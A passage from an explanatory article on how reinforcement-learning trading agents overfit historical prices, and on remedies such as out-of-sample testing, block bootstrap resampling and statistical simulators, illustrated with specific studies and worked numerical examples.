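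Testing on other assets can also hide memorisation, because stocks tend to rise and fall on the same days. Suppose an agent has memorised the direction of one stock on every day of a random walk, and its indicators, such as the volatility of the whole market, identify the day. The researcher then tests it on a second stock whose returns have a correlation of 0.3 with the first. With a daily standard deviation of 1%, the agent earns

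$$0.3\times 1\%\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.24\%\ \text{a day}$$

on a stock it has never seen, for an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 3.9. Yet it has learned nothing that would help it the following year. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their predictions only moved money between stocks and did not change the total invested.

| Cause of failure | Test on other assets, same dates | Test on later dates |
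|---|---|---|
| Memorised price path | can reveal it, unless the assets moved together | can reveal it |
| Lucky choice of agent | can reveal luck that was specific to the first assets | can reveal it |
| Changed market | cannot reveal it | can reveal it |
| No signal to learn | can reveal it | can reveal it |

Later dates are the better test of whether an agent would have made money, but a bad result there, such as that of the Turku agents, could have any of the four causes. Testing on other assets as well narrows the possibilities. If an agent fails on other stocks over its own training dates, it was already flawed before the market could change. If it succeeds there but fails on later dates, the market may have changed, or the agent may have memorised movements that the stocks shared. Withholding stretches of the training period, as described earlier, can separate these two explanations.

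### After the backtest ends

The most direct evidence comes from testing finished strategies on later prices. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) did this for 888 strategies written by users of Quantopian, a website for amateur and professional traders, with at least six months of later prices for each. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. Strategies that users had backtested more often also showed larger drops in performance.

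The weak link partly reflects the short follow-up. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4, which would hide most real differences in skill. The link between the number of backtests and the size of the drop is better evidence of overfitting, because noise alone would not produce it. But people wrote these strategies, mostly by hand, and the study is ten years old.

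Published stock-market patterns provide a longer record. Zhu and Cai cite McLean and Pontiff (2016), who found that returns from such patterns fell after the end of the original data and fell further after academic publication. The first drop suggests that the original researchers had chosen patterns whose past returns were partly luck. The second suggests that the market changed because investors read the papers and their trading reduced the profit. A trading agent could suffer both drops, especially if many investors train similar agents on the same public prices.

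Newer studies of AI and investment report similar results. According to Zhu and Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that hedge funds using AI did better than other funds at first, but their advantage shrank over time, even among the earliest users. Carlin and colleagues (2026) recorded stock recommendations from large language models every day, before anyone knew the outcome. The resulting portfolios leaned towards large, fast-growing companies whose shares had recently risen. After adjustment for these characteristics, they earned no statistically significant extra return. Zhu and Cai describe this study as preliminary.

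None of these results isolates reinforcement-learning agents trading with real money. Zhu and Cai found few audited records of live trading for any kind of AI. They conclude that no general AI method has publicly shown a lasting profit, after costs, beyond what exposure to known risks would explain. Their critical review selects and weighs studies rather than counting them systematically, so it gives no failure rate. Investors are using AI trading agents despite the lack of evidence. In July 2026, the American broker Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 accounts opened for trading by AI agents, with more than $100 million in them, but these figures don't measure profits.

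### Why published results lean towards success

Researchers are more likely to write up an agent that made money, and journals are more likely to accept it. This can mislead readers even if every researcher behaves well. Suppose 20 groups each train one worthless agent and test it once on a year of new data. The best of the 20 should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. If only that group publishes, readers see a single honest test with an excellent result. The deflated Sharpe ratio cannot correct for this, because nobody outside the other 19 groups knows about their attempts.

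Students usually have to submit a thesis whatever the result, which may be why the Turku thesis and the Delft thesis on euro trading are among the studies with less favorable results. Some failures are published elsewhere. Zhu and Cai mention a PPO agent that traded Bitcoin every minute and did not beat buy and hold. They also warn of the opposite bias, since a firm with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret. So the public record may miss some of the best agents as well as most of the worst.

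Errors that raise returns also tend to survive, because researchers may be less likely to look for a bug when their agent makes money than when it loses money. Zhu and Cai describe a published machine-learning strategy whose monthly profit came from using data before investors could have had them. The profit vanished once other researchers corrected the dates, and the journal later issued an expression of concern.

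A rising market can also make an agent with no skill look successful. Suppose stocks earn 10% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 16% and so a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. An agent tosses a coin each day to decide whether to hold 60% or 100% of its money in stocks. Before costs, it should earn 8% a year more than cash with a volatility of about 13%, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.61. Over five years, it has about a 90% chance of beating cash. Only a comparison with a portfolio that always holds 80% in stocks would show that the coin tosses added nothing.

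The plain policy-gradient agent trading Tesla performed much like buy and hold. In validation, it returned 102% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.21, while buy and hold returned 106% with a ratio of 1.24. In the test, both had a maximum drawdown of 29.93%. Neagu and colleagues conclude that the agent largely tracked the market.

The same rise can make results look better than they should across a whole literature. If a hundred research groups use American stock prices from the 2010s to test agents that stay mostly invested, nearly all of them will report profits. These results are not independent confirmations, because they all depend on the same ten years of prices, and a different decade could have reversed most of them together.

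Falling markets instead make cautious agents look better than they are, as happened in the cryptocurrency test by Gort and colleagues. All four Bitcoin agents in the competition study either lost less than a buy-and-hold strategy or made a small profit. But putting half the money in Bitcoin and keeping the rest in cash would have lost only about 17%, less than the deep Q-learning agent the researchers chose for the live competition.

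## Resampling history with the block bootstrap

Testing an agent on later prices can reveal that it memorised its training path, but can't fix the problem. To try to prevent memorisation, a researcher can train the agent on more than one path. The simplest way to get more paths is to cut the recorded history into pieces and join them in a new order. This is a form of *bootstrap*, a family of statistical methods that draw new samples at random from the observed data. Statisticians developed these methods to measure how uncertain an estimate is, and researchers later used them for training.

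### Why single days cannot be shuffled

The simplest bootstrap draws one observation at a time. With prices, it copies the return from a random day in the history, puts the day back and repeats until the new path is as long as the old one. The new path has roughly the same mix of good and bad days, but it loses every pattern that depends on their order.

The clearest of these patterns is that volatile days tend to follow volatile days. *Bootstrap Examples*, part of the documentation for the free statistics package arch, notes that squared market returns are more strongly related to their own past than unsquared returns are. A squared return measures the size of a move regardless of its direction.

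Suppose a market alternates between long calm stretches and equally long turbulent ones, with daily standard deviations of 0.5% and 2%. An agent that observes the volatility of the last 60 days can tell which stretch it is in and hold fewer stocks when the market is turbulent. If a researcher shuffles the days, nearly every 60-day window contains about 30 days of each kind, and the observed volatility stays close to 1.5%. It no longer predicts anything, so the agent learns to ignore it. Long crashes also disappear, because shuffling scatters their bad days over the whole path.

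Resampling must also draw the returns of all assets from the same months. Otherwise, stock returns from a crisis could be paired with interest rates from a boom. Ni, Li and colleagues (2020) do this in *Optimal Asset Allocation For Outperforming A Stochastic Benchmark Target*, where they resample a stock index together with an index of Treasury bills (short-term government debt).

### Three ways to draw blocks

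A block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive days instead of single ones, so the order within each stretch survives. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, credits a 1989 paper by Künsch with the breakthrough. For a history of *n* days and blocks of *b* days, the *moving block bootstrap* has four steps:

1. Pick a random starting day from the first *n* − *b* + 1 days, so that a whole block fits before the history ends.
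2. Copy the *b* days that begin there.
3. Pick another starting day, independently of the first, and add its block to the end of the new path.
4. Continue until the new path has at least *n* days, then cut off any surplus.

The *circular block bootstrap* treats the history as a ring, in which the first day follows the last, so a block can start on any of the *n* days. The *stationary bootstrap* (Politis and Romano, 1994) also varies the length of the blocks. After each copied day, the block ends with probability 1/*b*, so blocks last *b* days on average. When *b* is 20, about 5% of blocks last a single day and another 5% last 60 days or more.

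Here is one possible result of each method for a history of ten days and a block length of four:

| Method | Starting days drawn | New path |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 5, 1, 6 | 5 6 7 8, 1 2 3 4, 6 7 |
| Circular | 9, 5, 2 | 9 10 1 2, 5 6 7 8, 2 3 |
| Stationary | 4, 10, 7 | 4 5, 10 1 2 3 4, 7 8 9 |

The moving version has seven possible blocks in this example. Day 1 belongs to only one of them and day 5 to four, so days near the ends of the history are sampled too rarely. arch's *Time-series Bootstraps* advises against the moving version for this reason. The circular version uses all days equally often, but it creates an artificial link from the last day to the first.

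With fixed blocks of four, a join always follows the fourth day of the new path, so days 4 and 5 are less closely related than days 3 and 4. Random lengths make a join equally likely after any day, which gives the path the same statistical properties throughout. *Making Leveraged Exchange-Traded Funds Work for your Portfolio* (2025), which trains a neural network on resampled paths to allocate money, prefers random lengths partly because they make the paths less repetitive. But random lengths typically produce larger errors than fixed ones in estimating variance, the bootstrap's original purpose, according to *Theoretical comparisons of block bootstrap methods* (1999).

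Block length matters more. Blocks should be long enough to preserve the patterns of interest but short enough to give many different combinations. Bühlmann explains that the best length depends on the data, the statistic and the purpose. For estimating a variance, the best length grows with the cube root of the number of observations, so eight times as much data calls for blocks twice as long.

Ni and colleagues estimated that the best average block length was 1.8 months for American stock returns and 50.1 months for Treasury bills. For *squared* stock-market returns, the example in arch's documentation gives about 48 observations for blocks of random length and 55 for blocks of fixed length. The best blocks for the same market can therefore be longer if volatility matters than if only the returns do.

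When trading studies use the bootstrap for its original purpose, estimating uncertainty, their blocks are fairly short. *Alpha-R1* (2025), a study of a language model that selects trading signals, uses blocks of 5, 10 and 20 days because its system holds each position for five days. On an index of 300 Chinese stocks, the system earned 31.6 percentage points more per year than an agent trained with the A2C algorithm. With 10-day blocks, the 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from −4.8 to 66.8 points.

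### Resampling as a regulariser

Historical replay looks for the policy that earns the most on one path. Training on *M* resampled paths ξ* looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}J(\theta;\xi^{*m})$$

Karzanov and colleagues argue that resampling, like other forms of regularisation, makes training harder but stops the agent from memorising trades that cannot succeed again. If some resampled paths depart from the historical prices after a given day, an action that was profitable only because of the original prices that followed will sometimes lose money, and training makes the agent less likely to choose it.

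The argument is most convincing for an agent that can tell how far along the path it is, for example because its inputs include a day counter or its network has memory. Such an agent can learn a fixed schedule of trades, much as the game-playing agents of Cobbe and colleagues learned a fixed order of levels. Resampling makes the schedule useless. But an agent can also recognise a day by its indicators, wherever that day falls in the path.

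Resampling can also help a researcher choose the settings of a simple trading rule. Oliveira, Guzman and Firoozye (2025), in *(Non-Parametric) Bootstrap Robust Optimization for Portfolios and Trading Strategies*, apply it to a rule that buys an asset if its price has risen over a certain number of months and bets against it if the price has fallen. For each possible number of months, they calculate the rule's Sharpe ratio on many resampled paths. They then choose the number of months with the highest 25th-percentile Sharpe ratio, meaning the rule does at least that well on three quarters of the paths.

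They chose the setting on the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They report less overfitting and steadier results on the later data than with ordinary methods. A rule with one setting cannot memorise individual days, so this is evidence that resampling reduces the risk of choosing a setting that only did well by luck. It doesn't show that resampling stops a neural network with thousands of parameters from memorising the data, which is a harder problem.

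Other researchers constrain the network instead of changing the data. *AlphaZeroBeta* uses no synthetic data, so that its agent learns only from real prices. It treats each stock as a separate source of training examples and applies three standard regularisers. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, weight decay penalises large parameters, and early stopping ends training before the network overfits.

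### An agent that tries to improve on 60/40

At a conference on AI in finance in November 2025, Karzanov and colleagues presented the most detailed test of resampling for a trading agent. Every two business days, their PPO agent can change how it divides money among three portfolios: shares from developed countries, a 60/40 portfolio, and government bonds. The 60/40 portfolio holds 55% developed-country shares, 5% emerging-market shares, 20% corporate bonds, and 20% government bonds.

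Its reward compares its choice with that of an "oracle" that knows the future. Let *w* be the agent's split, *w*\* the oracle's, and μ the average daily returns of the three portfolios over the next 14 business days. The reward is

$$r=-\mu\cdot(w^{*}-w)$$

The oracle chooses the split with the best Sharpe ratio over the coming days, after a penalty for changing the previous split. If the oracle picks shares and they gain 0.10% a day while the agent's 60/40 portfolio gains 0.06%, the agent's reward is −0.04%. Karzanov and colleagues call this shortfall *regret*. The agent needs future prices only to calculate rewards in training, and it trades without them in the test.

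The formula gives the agent less reason to be cautious than the oracle's Sharpe ratio suggests. Because the oracle's split does not depend on what the agent chooses that day, the agent gets the highest immediate reward by holding whichever portfolio will gain most over the next 14 days, however risky it is. The oracle's return, like the market return that Neagu and colleagues subtracted from their agents' rewards, provides a standard of comparison but does not remove the incentive to memorise. The 14-day average does make each reward depend less on a single day's luck.

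The system also raises trading costs gradually. When the researchers charged full costs from the start, the agent often settled on a constant split or did poorly on new data. They therefore set the cost at training step *x* to

$$c(x)=0.25\%\times\left(\frac{x}{S}\right)^{a}$$

until step *S*, which comes after 100 episodes, and kept it at 0.25% from then on. In the first of three training periods *a* was 1, so the cost after 50 episodes was 0.125%. In the later periods *a* was 0.45 and the cost at that point was already about 0.18%, because those agents started with what earlier ones had learned.

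For the resampled paths, the researchers first considered a Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how returns move together, but rejected it because it misrepresented extreme returns. They chose the circular block bootstrap, with blocks each covering 70–90% of the training data. In their tests, agents did better with long blocks than with shorter ones, which the researchers attribute to the long-range patterns that long blocks preserve.

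Their text and pseudocode describe slightly different training schedules. In the text, the agent trains on the real path for ten episodes and then only on resampled paths, with a new one every ten episodes. In the pseudocode, a random draw every ten episodes gives the agent a new resampled path with probability 0.7 and otherwise returns it to the real one.

The researchers trained 20 agents for each of three test periods and averaged their results:

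| Test period | Annual return, agents / 60/40 | Sharpe ratio, agents / 60/40 | Maximum drawdown, agents / 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 6.4% / 5.6% | 0.857 / 0.803 | 10.8% / 12.2% |
| 2020–2021 | 12.8% / 10.5% | 0.844 / 0.868 | 26.6% / 21.6% |
| 2022–2023 | −0.7% / −2.6% | −0.005 / −0.183 | 20.5% / 22.5% |

The agents had a higher average return than the 60/40 portfolio in all three periods. In the pandemic years, though, extra risk can explain the lead. Dividing the returns by the Sharpe ratios implies a volatility of roughly 15% for the agents and 12% for the 60/40 portfolio. An investor with more than 60% in shares would also have earned more in those years and suffered a deeper fall in March 2020. The agents' results look better in the other two periods, when they had both higher returns and smaller drawdowns.

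The three differences in Sharpe ratio, the largest of which is 0.18, are small for tests of this length. Even if the agents' returns had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the 60/40 portfolio, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14 over five years and 0.22 over two. Averaging 20 agents removes much of the variation due to random starting points, but it does not remove the effect of chance in the test prices, which were the same for all 20.

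In the three training periods, the agents beat the 60/40 portfolio by 1.9, 1.0 and 1.0 percentage points a year. In the corresponding tests, they beat it by 0.8, 2.3 and 1.9 points. Agents that had memorised their training paths would have been much further ahead in training, so the finished agents had probably memorised little.

### What the bootstrap contributed

These results measure the whole system, which combines the resampled paths with the regret reward, the rising costs, the transfer of learning between periods and the choice of the best model on validation data. Any of these could have limited memorisation.

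The choice of reward affected both returns and risk. Karzanov and colleagues also trained agents with the differential Sharpe ratio, the reward Sood and colleagues had used. These agents returned 5.3%, 9.3% and −2.4% a year in the three tests, less than the regret agents each time. But they had slightly higher Sharpe ratios in the first two tests, 0.869 and 0.876, and smaller drawdowns.

Only an ablation isolates the effect of the bootstrap. The researchers removed parts of the system and plotted the accumulated return during training, averaged over 20 runs for each version. The complete system earned less than other versions on the training data, and its results fluctuated more, but it learned faster and did better on the validation and test data. Agents with both resampled paths and rising costs did better on the test data than agents with rising costs alone or agents with resampled paths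 but full costs from the start.

This is evidence that resampling helped, because the version with only the cost schedule differs from the complete system only in lacking resampling. But the results are shown only as curves, with no table of final results or error estimates. Resampling was also not enough on its own. In another version, the researchers kept the resampled paths and the cost schedule but rewarded the agent only for its return. That agent overfitted the training data and found no profitable strategy for new data.

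### How much survives in long blocks

Block length may explain why the return-maximising agent could still overfit. This explanation is an inference from how the method works, and Karzanov and colleagues did not test it.

With a history of ten years, or about 2,500 days, and blocks of 2,000 days, the circular bootstrap in arch, the package that the researchers cite, draws two blocks and cuts the second to 500 days. The new path has one break where the blocks meet, and another wherever a block runs past the end of the history and continues from the first day of the history. It has two breaks on average and at most three.

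Suppose the agent observes indicators that cover the last 60 days. A memorised link connects such a 60-day window with the return on the following day, so it survives whenever those 61 days stay together. Each break destroys at most 60 of the path's 2,440 windows. Two breaks therefore leave about 95% of them exactly as they were in the real history, along with the returns that followed. This table gives the share of links that survive for several block lengths and for indicators that cover 60 days, five days or one:

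| Block length in days | Average number of breaks | 60 days and next return | 5 days and next return | 1 day and next return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 95% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 250 | 10 | 75% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 60 | 42 | almost none | 92% | 98% |
| 20 | 125 | almost none | 75% | 95% |

In the random-walk example, an agent that had memorised every day earned 0.80% a day on its training path. If it recognises each day by the last 60 returns, it still earns about 0.76% a day on paths made from 2,000-day blocks, so training rewards memorisation almost as much as before. With 20-day blocks, the same agent would earn nothing, because the 60 returns and the day after them never fit into one block.

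Short blocks, however, break up longer patterns. On paths made of 20-day blocks, only about 10 of the last 60 days come from the same block as the next return. If a two-month trend really helps predict the next day's return, most of that relationship disappears from the training data and the agent cannot learn it. A year-long bear market is also split into separate bad months with ordinary months in between.

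Even short blocks don't prevent every kind of memorisation. The agent in this study also observes the latest returns of the three portfolios and three market indices, which are enough to identify the date. If an agent relied on these returns alone, 95% of the links it had memorised from one day to the next would remain intact on paths made from 20-day blocks. Only shuffling single days would break these links, but that would also remove any real relationship between consecutive days.

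This dilemma exists at every block length. A block long enough to preserve a real 60-day pattern also preserves every coincidental pattern of that length, because the bootstrap cannot distinguish between them.

The result also depends on whether the researcher calculates the indicators before or after resampling. If the researcher resamples the returns first and then calculates the indicators, any indicator window that spans a break between blocks mixes two periods of history. If the researcher calculates the indicators first and then resamples whole rows of data, each row keeps the indicators from its original date. Even 20-day blocks then leave 95% of the links between consecutive rows intact, however many days the indicators cover. Karzanov and colleagues do not state which order they used.

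Bühlmann shows that the breaks between blocks create pairs of neighbouring values that never occurred in the original data and can badly distort an estimate. Statisticians usually avoid this by resampling whole windows, so that no calculation crosses a break. But for an agent that might memorise its data, these artificial pairs help by making memorisation less profitable.

Long blocks also leave some days out of the training data and repeat others. In a path made from 2,000-day blocks, about 400 of the 2,500 real days are missing on average, and another 400 appear twice. If the agent gets a new resampled path 70% of the time, a given day is missing from about 11% of its training. This should make the agent depend a little less on any particular event, and may explain some of the improvement in the ablation. Repeating the ablation with blocks of 20, 60 and 250 days would show whether the breaks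 or the missing days matter more.

### A policy that cannot recognise the date

Restricting what the agent observes avoids the dilemma about block length. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to manage pension savings for 30 years, dividing them between stocks and Treasury bills once a year. Since the investor cannot affect the market, they calculated the final wealth on each path directly and adjusted the network to improve it, instead of using reinforcement learning in the usual sense. They aimed to finish ahead of a 50/50 portfolio by the equivalent of 1% a year.

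They made 100,000 training paths from monthly data for 1926 to 2015, resampled in random blocks averaging six months. On 10,000 test paths with an average block length of two years, the policy had a median final wealth of 921, compared with 629 for the 50/50 portfolio. When they varied the average block length in the test from one to ten years, the policy's median stayed between 909 and 928.

Much of this lead came from holding more in stocks, about 80% on average, so the researchers also compared the policy with a fixed 80/20 portfolio. The policy missed its target on 37.3% of the paths and the fixed portfolio on 46.8%, although the fixed portfolio gained more on the best paths.

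The training and test paths came from the same 90 years of data. Ni and colleagues prove that, with their settings, the probability that any training path matches any test path is below 10⁻²⁹. An agent could still memorise the history, because the 100,000 training paths contain 36 million months drawn from only 1,080 real ones. Each real month appears about 33,000 times in training and then again in the tests.

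The policy's inputs give better protection. It observes only its own wealth, the wealth of the 50/50 portfolio and the time left, which are of little use for predicting which month of history comes next. Ni and colleagues deliberately left out market prices because they expected prices to cause overfitting unless they could predict returns.

A stricter test supports this design. The researchers trained one policy on paths from 1926–1985 and another on paths from the whole period, then tested both on 15-year paths made from 1986–2015. The results were almost identical, so training on the test years gave the second policy no visible advantage. The drawback of this design is that the policy cannot respond to market signals. It can only take more risk when behind its target and less when ahead.

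### Jumping between similar moments

The block bootstrap joins periods at random, so a calm day can suddenly lead into the middle of a crash. Ragel and Challet (2024), in *Consistent Time Travel for Realistic Interactions with Historical Data*, join only moments that resemble each other. They mainly aim to make the market react to the agent, which ordinary replay cannot do.

They study *market making*, the business of offering to buy and sell the same share at all times and earning the difference between the two prices. A market maker's own offers change the order book, and other traders respond to them. The method, which the researchers call time travel, works as follows:

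1. The agent places its buy and sell offers at the best or second-best price on each side, or sells off everything it holds.
2. The program works out which changes these offers would cause in the order book, such as a new buy order at the best price.
3. It searches the same day for other moments with a similar gap between the best buying and selling prices and the same imbalance, meaning that the same side has more shares on offer at the best price. The same kinds of changes must also have occurred within the next 20 events.
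4. It picks one of these moments at random and continues from there. If there is none, the replay simply carries on.

After the jump, the agent therefore sees the orders that real traders placed after similar changes. It also sees many continuations of similar situations. In the terms of the dynamic-context theorems, this lets the agent average over the futures of all moments of the same type, if the researcher defines "similar" well.

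Ragel and Challet tested the method on the shares of the French oil company Total over four days in January 2016, with about 200,000 order-book events a day. For each day they trained 48 agents with ordinary replay and 48 with jumps. They tested every agent both with ordinary replay and with jumps, on its training day and on the other three. The table gives the average gain each time the agent updated its offers.

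| Training | Test | Gain on the training day | Gain on other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Jumps | 18.6 | 13.2 |
| Replay | Jumps | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Replay | Replay | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Jumps | Replay | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Agents trained with jumps did best when the test also had jumps, but on ordinary replay they earned less than agents trained on replay. This suggests that the jumps did not work mainly as a regulariser, because a regulariser should also have helped on ordinary replay of new days. There was also little memorisation to prevent, since agents trained and tested on replay earned almost the same on new days as on their training day. This is probably because they observed only the imbalance, the price gap, and whether they held more shares than they owed.

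With jumps in both training and testing, the gain fell from 18.6 on the training days to 13.2 on new days, by far the largest generalisation gap of any version. Ragel and Challet suggest the jumping data contain more information to learn. Another possible reason is that the agent's actions influence where it jumps, which may let it learn routes between moments of a particular day.

The larger gains would matter in practice only if real traders react to the agent's orders as the jumps imply. Ragel and Challet believe the jumps are closer to reality than a replay without reactions, but they cannot confirm this from their data, because no real market maker followed the agent's policy on those days. The tests also cover only one share in one week, and the agents kept learning during them.

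## Training on statistical simulators

A statistical simulator generates new returns, whereas resampling reuses historical ones. The researcher chooses a formula for how prices move, estimates its parameters from history and then draws as many paths as the agent needs. If every episode uses a new path, the agent gains nothing by recognising a particular day. But it cannot learn a useful pattern in real prices that the formula leaves out, however many simulated paths it trains on.

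*Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (Gelissen and Yuan, 2026) provides the most informative comparison of simulated and historical training. Gelissen and Yuan trained the same kind of agent in four ways and tested all four on the same later months. Their simulator has several layers, so this explanation starts with the simplest model of a single asset.

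### Simulating one asset

Under geometric Brownian motion, each day's price is the previous one multiplied by a random factor:

$$S_{t+1}=S_t\exp\left[\left(\mu-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}\,z_t\right]$$

Here μ is the yearly drift, σ the yearly volatility, Δ one trading day as a fraction of a year (1/252) and *z* a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. At most two parameters, μ and σ, need to be fitted. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) sets the drift to zero and the volatility to 19%, the index's volatility from 1996 to 2017. The simulated paths have no volatility clusters, jumps, regime changes or long crises, a limitation stated in the paper.

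Simulators based on geometric Brownian motion also make crashes far too rare, because they assume that logarithmic returns are normally distributed. In Gelissen and Yuan's data, which start in December 2013, the S&P 500's worst daily fall was about 12%. As a logarithmic return, that is more than 11 standard deviations, and a normal distribution would produce such a fall about once in 10³⁰ days.

An agent also can't learn when to buy or sell from these paths, because each shock is independent of the past. The best policy is to hold a constant share in stocks. If stocks are expected to earn 4 percentage points more than cash with a volatility of 19%, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.04/(2 × 0.19²) ≈ 55% in stocks every day, ignoring trading costs.

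GARCH models (the letters stand for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) let the volatility change. Each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and on the size of the previous day's shock, ε:

$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2+\beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

Suppose returns are in percent, with ω = 0.02, α = 0.10 and β = 0.88, which gives a long-run standard deviation of 1%. If the market falls 4% in a day, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.88 × 1 = 2.5, a standard deviation of about 1.6%. The extra variance takes about 34 days to halve. An agent can learn from paths like these to hold less after a large market move. Drawing the shocks from Student's *t* distribution instead of a normal distribution makes extreme days more common.

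Gelissen and Yuan choose among 12 such models for each asset. They discard any that leave detectable patterns in the shocks or in their squares, then pick from the rest using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. A basic GARCH model doesn't make the *direction* of prices predictable, so if real markets have trends, the researcher must add a term for them. Some of the 12 models let a return depend on the one before it.

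### Simulating several assets together

If a researcher simulates seven assets separately, they move independently, and a portfolio of all seven looks much safer than it really is. A *copula* is a formula for how assets move together, whatever the distribution of each one. Simulating with a copula takes four steps:

1. Replace each recorded return by its percentile in the fitted distribution for that asset.
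2. Fit the copula to these percentiles.
3. Draw new sets of percentiles from the copula, one percentile per asset.
4. Turn each percentile back into a return for its asset.

If two stocks are linked by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 and the first has a return at its 5th percentile, the typical return for the second is at about its 21st percentile. However, the Gaussian copula understates joint crashes. As the definition of a crash becomes more extreme, the chance that the second stock crashes when the first one does shrinks to zero. With a Student-*t* copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, that chance levels off at about 25%.

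A *vine* copula models more than two assets by combining two-asset copulas. With American stocks, Chinese stocks and gold, one copula links American to Chinese stocks, another links Chinese stocks to gold, and a third links American stocks to gold after allowing for what Chinese stocks did. Seven assets need 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 two-asset copulas. Gelissen and Yuan use a Student-*t* copula for each, and small neural networks adjust the 21 correlations over time.

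The vine copula makes the common simplifying assumption that, after accounting for Chinese stocks, the remaining link between American stocks and gold has the same form whether Chinese stocks have just boomed or crashed.

| Feature of real returns | Geometric Brownian motion | GARCH with Student-*t* shocks | The same with a Student-*t* copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return and overall volatility | kept | kept | kept |
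| Extreme days | lost | kept | kept |
| Calm and turbulent stretches | lost | kept | kept |
| Assets crashing together | lost | lost | kept |
| Patterns that predict direction | lost | only if the formula has a term for them | only if the formula has a term for them |

### One agent, four kinds of training

Gelissen and Yuan's agents divide money once a month among three American stock indices, three Chinese stock funds and a gold fund. They can bet against an asset with up to 20% of the portfolio. They learn with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, and use a network with memory. The network receives more than enough data to identify a date: 24 numbers for each of the past 30 months, including recent returns, volatilities and the agent's own holdings.

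The reward is the gain in the investor's utility minus a small penalty for risk. The penalty is based on the average of the worst 5% of 512 possible outcomes for the month, simulated from the fitted vine.

To generate training paths, the simulator draws whole months. It converts percentiles back into returns using the distribution of recorded months, so no asset can have a simulated month worse than its worst month in the training data. The simulated correlations differ from the historical ones by 0.04 on average. This comparison uses the same months the researchers fitted the simulator to, so it doesn't show that the paths resemble later markets. Gelissen and Yuan also prove a bound on the loss that errors in the fitted model can cause.

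The training history covers 114 months. Each training path has 30 months of context followed by 24 monthly decisions, and a 54-month window fits into 114 months in 61 positions. That matches the 61 historical paths the researchers used, which therefore overlap heavily. Together they contain only 84 different months of decisions, enough for three and a half paths whose decision periods don't overlap.

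In the *mixed* scheme, each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, 621 on 100 simulated paths and 379 on 61 historical paths. It then went through the historical paths once more. The other schemes used historical paths only, simulated paths followed by historical ones, or simulated paths only. The researchers trained ten agents per scheme, using the same ten random seeds for every scheme, and averaged the ten portfolios into one strategy.

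The test ran from the end of July 2024 to early July 2026. Two of the 24 monthly periods had fewer than 15 trading days shared by the American and Chinese markets, and the main results leave them out.

One of the measures is the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed return that an investor would find exactly as attractive as the strategy's uncertain returns. It depends on how much the investor dislikes risk. With the study's risk aversion of 2, the annual figure is

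$$\text{CE}=\left(\frac{n}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+R_t}}\right)^{n/Y}-1$$

where *R* is the return in each of *n* months and *Y* is the number of years. A strategy that gains 10% in one month and loses 10% in the next has an average return of zero, but its monthly certainty equivalent is −1%.

| Training | Annual growth | Sharpe ratio | Certainty equivalent | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
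| Mixed, then historical | 34.13% | 2.309 | 33.07% | 0.351 |
| Historical only | 33.05% | 2.441 | 32.18% | 0.600 |
| Synthetic, then historical | 32.26% | 1.939 | 30.90% | 0.354 |
| Synthetic only | 24.63% | 1.677 | 23.55% | 0.365 |
| Equal weights (no training) | 24.37% | 1.702 | 23.38% | 0 |

Agents trained only on simulated paths did about as well as an equal-weight portfolio, which involves no learning. The three schemes that included real prices had certainty equivalents at least seven points higher. The agents seem to have learned what was useful in these 22 months from the real prices.

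Adding simulated paths to the historical ones made little difference to returns. Mixed training had slightly higher growth than historical training but also higher volatility, and so a lower Sharpe ratio. It led by 0.9 points in certainty equivalent when two periods were omitted, but over all 24 periods it had 30.38%, against 30.51% for historical training. One of the omitted periods had 14 shared trading days, one fewer than the minimum.

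Gelissen and Yuan resampled the test months in blocks of three to test whether the mixed scheme's certainty equivalent was higher than that of each of the other three schemes. Because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, they adjusted the p-values by Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest by three. The lead over synthetic-only training had a p-value of 0.036 before adjustment and 0.11 after. For the other two comparisons, the adjusted p-value was 0.64, and the 95% intervals for the difference ran from about −8 points to more than +10. Twenty-two months of test data are too few to rank the three schemes that used real prices.

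The result also provides no evidence that simulated paths fixed a memorisation problem. The agents trained only on historical data had the best Sharpe ratio in the test, which would be unlikely if replaying 61 overlapping windows had seriously harmed them.

### Less trading

The clear difference is in turnover. Mixed training cut it by 41.5% compared with historical training, and turnover was between 0.35 and 0.37 under all three schemes that used simulated paths. One plausible explanation is that simulated returns are hard to predict from one month to the next, so an agent that reacts to every recent move pays trading costs for no gain. A historical path always repeats the same sequence of months, so some of those reactions are profitable every time.

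The lower turnover saves a modest amount. At the study's cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, it saves 12 × 0.249 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3% of the portfolio a year, which the growth figures already include. At the 0.25% that Karzanov and colleagues charged their agents, it would save about 0.75%.

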